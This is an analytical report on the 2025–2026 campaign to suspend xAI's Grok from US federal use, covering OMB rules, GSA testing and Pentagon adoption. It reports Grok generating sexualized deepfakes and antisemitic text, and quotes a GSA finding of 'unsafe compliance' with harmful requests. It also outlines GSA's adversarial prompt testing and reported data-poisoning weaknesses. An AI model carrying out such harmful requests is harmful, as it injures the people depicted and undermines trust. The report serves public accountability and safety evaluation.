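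Branch's claim that agencies could suspend Grok without new legislation is much stronger. OMB's rules don't require any agency to use Grok, and an agency can stop using a product without proving it harmful. Branch described suspension as routine risk management that doesn't assume wrongdoing. Suspending use of Grok would also be milder than formally suspending xAI as a contractor, which would generally bar the company from new federal contracts.

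Branch went further and argued that the government was obliged to suspend Grok, a claim the memoranda do not clearly support. Public Citizen would also struggle to enforce such an obligation in court, because M-25-21 creates no rights for the public and the executive order has a similar disclaimer.

### Truth-seeking, neutrality and what Kratsios told the Senate

Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gave the coalition a separate argument that does not depend on high-impact uses. The order sets two principles for the large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires truthful answers when a user asks for "factual information or analysis". The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model unless the user asks for those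 judgments or can readily see them.

Neither principle fits the sexual images well. Someone who asks Grok to undress a woman in a photograph is not looking for facts, and the resulting image is not a partisan judgment. The order's opening section does mention images, but its example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The coalition's older complaints fit much better, because the truth-seeking principle rules out answers such as false claims about the Holocaust.

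The coalition also claimed that the administration had already conceded the point. At a Senate hearing on September 10, 2025, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada confronted Kratsios with examples of Grok's antisemitism and asked him to commit to keeping AI that promotes such material out of federal agencies. Kratsios promised only to carry out the executive order. "That's not the answer," she replied, according to a transcript from her office. But he agreed that her examples "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate".

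Public Citizen quoted two other, more general exchanges in October. Ed Markey of Massachusetts showed Kratsios a post in which Grok described itself as trained on conservative ideology. Kratsios answered that a model would violate the order "if the model wasn't truth seeking or accurate". He told Eric Schmitt of Missouri that the consequences of selling the government such a model were "pretty harsh".

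In this testimony, Kratsios accepted that particular outputs were the kind of behavior the order was meant to prevent, a significant concession from the president's science adviser. He did not say that Grok had failed a review or that agencies could not buy it. The coalition therefore overstated his position by calling the testimony an official acknowledgment that Grok's reported outputs violated the order and OMB's guidance. Kratsios also testified more than three months before the images spread, so his answers cannot show that the administration thought the order covered them.

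OMB had not yet told agencies how to apply the order, either. It did so on December 11 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum that the February letter did not cite. The memorandum requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend one. For image generators, agencies need only draw on the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can.

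Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) concluded that the December guidance does not prohibit any particular model. The guidance mainly requires vendors to disclose information such as their acceptable use policies and summaries of their models' known risks. An agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, so a single bad answer from Grok would not automatically end its use.

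Merve Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed all three letters. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) called the rules' treatment of existing contracts a "massive loophole" and wanted the government to suspend any vendor that could not comply. This proposal for stricter rules implies that the current ones may leave the Grok agreements unaffected.

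### Do the image failures bear on government use?

The main factual objection to the campaign is that the scandal involved a different product, Grok Imagine, which GSA's agreement does not list. An agency can also limit what its version of a chatbot does and who can use it. The failure of filters on a public social network is therefore weak evidence of how accurately a text model summarizes documents for a civil servant.

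The campaign replies that the same company decides how to test and restrict both products. Branch traced the images to years of choices at X and xAI, including cutting moderation staff and marketing Grok as willing to answer "spicy" questions. In February 2025, Musk invited users to post their "best unhinged" sexual output from Grok. The campaign sees the image failures as evidence of how xAI handles foreseeable risks in general.

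This reply is persuasive about xAI's reliability as a supplier. The company underrated the risk of deepfakes, was slow to restrict them, and claimed to have blocked them on its app and website, though journalists found that the block was not working. An agency that depends on xAI's assurances about security or accuracy has good reason to consider that record. The images are much weaker evidence about specific faults in the government's version, such as how often it gets facts wrong. Grok's antisemitic posts are more relevant to those faults because they were text, although they also came from the public chatbot.

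The more agencies rely on xAI's own safeguards, the more the company's record matters. There is some evidence that the government relies on vendors' safeguards. Hickok quoted an official statement that USAi, the GSA platform where federal employees can try AI models, has no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers". But xAI was not among the USAi vendors Hickok listed, so the statement does not show how agencies had set up Grok. The public cannot inspect the "government versions" of these models or see how agencies tested them. The coalition demanded test results to fill this gap, and those results would be better evidence than anything Grok did on X.

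### Censorship, innovation and singling out Grok

Branch expected critics to call suspension censorship of a company that conservatives favor. He answered that procurement decisions assess risk and reliability, not viewpoints, and that agencies routinely drop vendors that fail to meet safety standards. This is a good defense of the complaint about the images, since people of any politics can object to sexual pictures of children. It is less convincing for the August letter, which asked OMB to exclude Grok partly for its ideological slant. The executive order makes ideology a legitimate test for federal purchases, but a coalition of mostly progressive groups was likely to look political when using that test.

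Branch answered the charge that suspension would hurt American innovation by saying that the question was whether to keep using one troubled system, not whether the country should lead in AI. The immediate harm from a pause does seem small, because agencies can use models from several other American companies. But removing a supplier would slightly reduce competition, and under OMB's purchasing rules, agencies should avoid depending on a single vendor.

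Branch gave a weaker answer to the complaint that every language model has flaws and that singling out Grok is unfair. He argued that governance "is not comparative in that sense" and that risks elsewhere do not excuse Grok's failures. But agencies choosing between products have to compare them. The comparison helps his case on images, because rival chatbots produced no such images in the Reuters test. The complaint has more force against the campaign's case about text, since every language model sometimes produces false or biased answers. Public Citizen argued in August that the government should not trust any language model until Congress had passed strong regulation.

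## What did the agencies and the Pentagon do?

No federal agency appears to have publicly suspended Grok because of the images. GSA kept selling it to civilian agencies, though few used it. The Pentagon greatly expanded access to Grok. In January 2026 its general AI platform offered only Google's Gemini. By September, Grok was available to about 3 million personnel for unclassified work, and a senior official had sworn that US forces had used it in a war.

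### GSA's tests

GSA began testing Grok before offering it to agencies. The agency's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the method in August 2025 in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*. Testers first ran a model without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user types. They then added a system prompt, and finally a "negative" one, to attack the model "from as many angles as possible". Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came after xAI had apparently added an instruction not to "shy away" from certain claims. Comparing Grok's behavior with and without such an instruction could show whether the problem came from the instruction, which GSA could avoid by writing its own, or from the model itself.

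GSA launched USAi, its platform for trying out models, that same month. An official told FedScoop that GSA would act as a "curator of sorts", and Grok was not in the first selection. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* quotes a GSA statement that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

According to an unnamed GSA official in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, GSA's safety team tried to reproduce the reported failures in Grok 3 and Grok 4, tested for systemic bias and looked for the root cause. The office of GSA's chief data officer then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines, three months before the sexualized images spread. GSA does not appear to have published the test results or the guidelines, so outsiders can't tell how often Grok failed or how strict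 the standard was.

A later GSA assessment was much harsher. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (February 27, 2026) revealed that a GSA team studying AI had sent top officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team wrote that the failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Unsafe compliance means carrying out a harmful request that the model should refuse. An unguarded configuration is probably one without protective instructions or outside filters.

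If so, the two findings are compatible. Grok 4 could have met GSA's guidelines when given the right instructions and still have complied with harmful requests without them. The risk would then depend on how each agency set Grok up. The newspaper quoted the later report directly, so the quoted wording is probably reliable. However, its account of how the report circulated rests on anonymous sources, and GSA has not released the text.

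The same sources said that GSA was keeping Grok off USAi largely because of safety concerns. GSA officials had recently received instructions to put xAI's logo on the site, but users could choose only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. An agency could buy Grok for 42 cents but could not try it on the government's testing platform. These positions are compatible because the OneGov agreement sets a price and leaves each agency to decide whether a product is safe for its purposes, whereas GSA itself provides access to the models on USAi.

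Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, defended the agency's work. He said it evaluated models through "a comprehensive internal review process" and had "followed established procedures" with xAI. He also said GSA maintained its "determination to keep it on schedule", probably referring to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's list of products and services that agencies can buy. In the parts of his statement that the newspaper quoted, he did not dispute the team's finding.

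### How much civilian agencies used Grok

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and OMB combines them. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found that only three of the more than 400 entries that named a vendor in the 2025 inventory involved xAI or Grok. OpenAI's models, including those behind Microsoft Copilot, were involved in 234 entries, Google's products in 33 and Anthropic's Claude in 26.

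The three entries seem to be limited tests or pilots at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. Reuters also found staff at the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services using Grok to draft documents or post on social media. The total does not appear to include those uses, so it is better read as a sign that Grok's share is small than as an exact count. Agencies also varied in how they defined a "use" and often left the vendor's name blank. The inventory does not cover the Pentagon.

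These figures cannot show whether the scandal deterred agencies from using Grok, because they cover 2025 and the images spread only in the last days of that year. By then, Grok had been on sale through OneGov for about three months. Microsoft, whose software many offices already used, boosted OpenAI's total.

Other evidence from the spring of 2026 points to weak demand. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that xAI had lost a bid in April to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok did not meet the department's requirements. The Agriculture Department said it was "proud to sponsor" Grok for FedRAMP High, a security authorization for cloud services that handle sensitive unclassified data, but three of its IT staff knew of no one there using it. Grok's lack of this authorization may explain part of the low use, since many agencies cannot put sensitive data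 into a service without one.

### USAi and America.gov

On the civilian side, GSA added Grok to USAi later in 2026. USAi had earlier listed no xAI models, but its *API documentation*, a technical guide for agency programmers, now lists Grok 4, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6 alongside models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. GSA does not appear to have announced the addition or explained how it resolved its staff's concerns. It may have tested newer versions and found them better, or decided that the risk was acceptable.

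The addition matters because other agencies rely on GSA's judgment. Agencies have had to pay for USAi since September (Will, 2026, in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*), and GSA presents its testing as part of the service. Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, said in October that GSA handled the "boring" work of acquisition and testing so that other agencies could "just rapidly turn the key" (Bracken, 2026, in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). But according to the official statement Hickok quoted, USAi added no guardrails beyond those of the model providers. If that is still true, an agency that builds a tool on Grok through USAi depends on xAI's safeguards and its own, which is close to the situation that worried GSA's staff.

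The most visible civilian use began on September 29, when the White House launched America.gov, a GSA-operated website where anyone can ask a chatbot about federal services. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, said it runs on Grok and Gemini (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). People can ask how to replace a Social Security card or compare Medicare plans, but the site does not prominently identify the models behind its answers, so users cannot easily tell which errors are Grok's. The administration wants people to be able to complete applications and renewals there by early 2027. That would bring the site closer to the decisions about public services that OMB's rules treat as high-impact, though helping someone fill in a form is different from deciding whether to approve it.

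The OneGov agreement has not changed. GSA's purchasing page, *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence," the administration's term for AI), still offered Grok on the original terms when GSA updated it on November 25. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to percentage discounts on usage, which run until December 2028 and January 2029 respectively. GSA lists no offer for Grok beyond March 2027.

### From Hegseth's announcement to the classified networks

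The Pentagon planned to adopt Grok before the scandal. When it launched GenAI.mil with Gemini in December 2025, officials said that Grok, ChatGPT and Claude would soon follow, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The deepfakes therefore gave the department a reason to reconsider a supplier it had already chosen.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed the plan in a speech at SpaceX in South Texas on January 12, the same day Ofcom opened its investigation of X. Hegseth said Grok would go live inside the department later that month and that leading AI models would soon be on "every unclassified and classified network". Newsday reported that he wanted systems free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" and dismissed models "that won't allow you to fight wars". According to the Washington Examiner's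 *Hegseth to partner with Musk’s Grok for ‘AI exploitation’ in Pentagon* (2026), he said the Pentagon judged AI partners on criteria including factual accuracy and relevance to its missions, but he did not mention the images. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about them.

In February, xAI and the Pentagon agreed to use Grok in classified systems. Axios reported the agreement on February 23, and the contract has not been published. The Wall Street Journal reported that xAI had accepted a clause allowing the military to use its models in all lawful scenarios.

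Four days later the newspaper described several warnings from inside the national security agencies. The oldest came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US military networks. People familiar with the work said that a classified NSA review of language models in November 2024 had found security concerns with Grok that other models, such as Claude, did not share. They said the review had deterred parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had also declined to pursue any use of Grok, in part because xAI had not tried hard enough to break into its own technology to find weaknesses. People who had reviewed Grok for the government said more recent tests suggested that it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system relies on.

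The responsible AI team, led by Matthew Johnson, separately sent memos up the chain of command, describing Grok's safety problems and questioning whether it met government ethics standards. Johnson left about two weeks before the article appeared. Sources said he resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought in the push to expand AI. He did not confirm this and referred the newspaper to a public post in which he praised his team and said it had faced "impossible situations".

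All these accounts rely on people the newspaper did not name, and the government has released neither the NSA review nor the memos. The claims are fairly credible evidence that officials had raised concerns, because they come from several parts of government and describe specific documents. They are weaker evidence about Grok in 2026, because the NSA studied a model from 2024 that xAI has since replaced several times. One critic, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said on the record that he did not believe Grok was Claude's "peer" across the capabilities the department needed. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board.

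On May 1 the Pentagon announced wider agreements for its classified networks. Warren (2026) lists eight companies, including SpaceX, which owns xAI, while Reuters counted seven. The Pentagon said it would use their technology to combine data and support military decisions, and that the agreements allowed any "lawful operational use". It did not publish the contracts. In July Warren asked Hegseth for their full text, their differences from xAI's February terms, and the department's tests comparing the models. No answer appears to be public.

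### The Iran statement and the launch on GenAI.mil

The strongest official claim for Grok came in a lawsuit about pollution. The civil rights organization NAACP alleges that xAI is illegally polluting the air at its data center near Memphis. The Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the military needed the site. It submitted a sworn statement dated June 15 from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He wrote that Grok had "enabled" the military to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran (Fields, 2026, in *Pentagon AI chief*). He also listed more routine uses, such as planning, writing reports and forecasting supply needs.

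A sworn statement from the official responsible for the technology is better evidence of use than an anonymous account, because a deliberate lie could be perjury. But Stanley was trying to persuade a judge that the data center was vital, so he had a strong reason to stress Grok's importance. The passages Fields quotes do not show what Grok contributed to the strikes. "Enabled" could mean that it helped choose targets or that it prepared paperwork for the people who did. The passages also include no estimate of how many targets the military would have hit without Grok, so they do not show how much it added.

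A month earlier, however, a Pentagon source had told Reuters that many staff preferred other companies' tools and that researchers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, generally did not use Grok because it was "just not the best model out there". Both accounts could be true, because a research agency and a wartime command have different needs and may have different models available.

Grok reached GenAI.mil on August 31, seven months after the date Hegseth had given. The Department of War announced it as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government"; Starshield AI is another name for the business that began as xAI. The delay is probably weak evidence of concerns about Grok in particular, since ChatGPT joined the same day after its own long wait. Vincent reported that both products had cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security tier for sensitive but unclassified information. That clearance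 covers data protection, not whether the answers are accurate or the model refuses harmful requests.

*Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil already had 1.7 million users by then. They had joined when Gemini was the only model, so the figure does not measure demand for Grok. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a figure that does. The Pentagon said staff could use Grok for tasks such as market research before purchases and managing supply chains. The features Quiroz-Gutierrez describes are different levels of reasoning, not image editing.

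### Why the government kept Grok

The Pentagon has never publicly explained how it weighed the images, but its other statements make clear why it wanted Grok, and the case is a serious one. A military that relies on one AI company is exposed if that company fails, raises its prices or objects to a mission. An unnamed official told Vincent that the Pentagon wanted to avoid "vendor lock" and was moving at "wartime speed" to adopt tools faster than its adversaries could adapt. Waiting for a new review of every supplier would delay adoption in a field where models change every few months. The images also came from a separate consumer product.

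Officials also found Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games, people familiar with the discussions told The Wall Street Journal. A model that often refuses hostile requests would do this poorly, so Grok's weaker restraints may be an advantage, although the sources did not make that connection. This is a good argument for using Grok in war games, but not for giving it to everyone for office work.

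The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthened the case for keeping Grok. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed every lawful use, arguing that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Around the end of February, it labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems. Until then, the military had relied on Claude more than Grok, and had used it in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the former president of Venezuela. Google and OpenAI did not yet have approval for classified work, so for a few days xAI was the main alternative that had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. This was less than a month after the coalition's third letter asking for Grok's suspension.

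That shortage soon eased. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 28, and Google was among the companies added on May 1. Dropping Grok would have been easier after that, though the Pentagon had fewer alternatives than the list of eight companies suggests. Several of them mainly sell chips, cloud services or other software, and Warren noted that one, Reflection, had not yet released a model to the public. Grok may also have given the Pentagon leverage over Anthropic. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard.

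In late August a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon's designation and its actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless", according to Vincent. The ruling undercut the official reason for excluding Claude but did not require the Pentagon to buy it, and the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT, but not Claude, to GenAI.mil the following week. Claude is widely available to civilian agencies again. GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic in October, with a 40 percent discount and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A lack of alternatives is therefore little reason for civilian agencies to keep Grok.

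Musk's political position may have mattered too. He lobbied for federal use of Grok, and his Department of Government Efficiency told Homeland Security officials to use it before their department had approved it, Reuters reported. But GSA held back its first agreement in 2025, Veterans Affairs reportedly rejected xAI's bid, and most civilian agencies chose other products. No public document shows that Musk's influence decided the Pentagon's choice, and the Pentagon's wish for models without supplier restrictions would explain much of that choice anyway.
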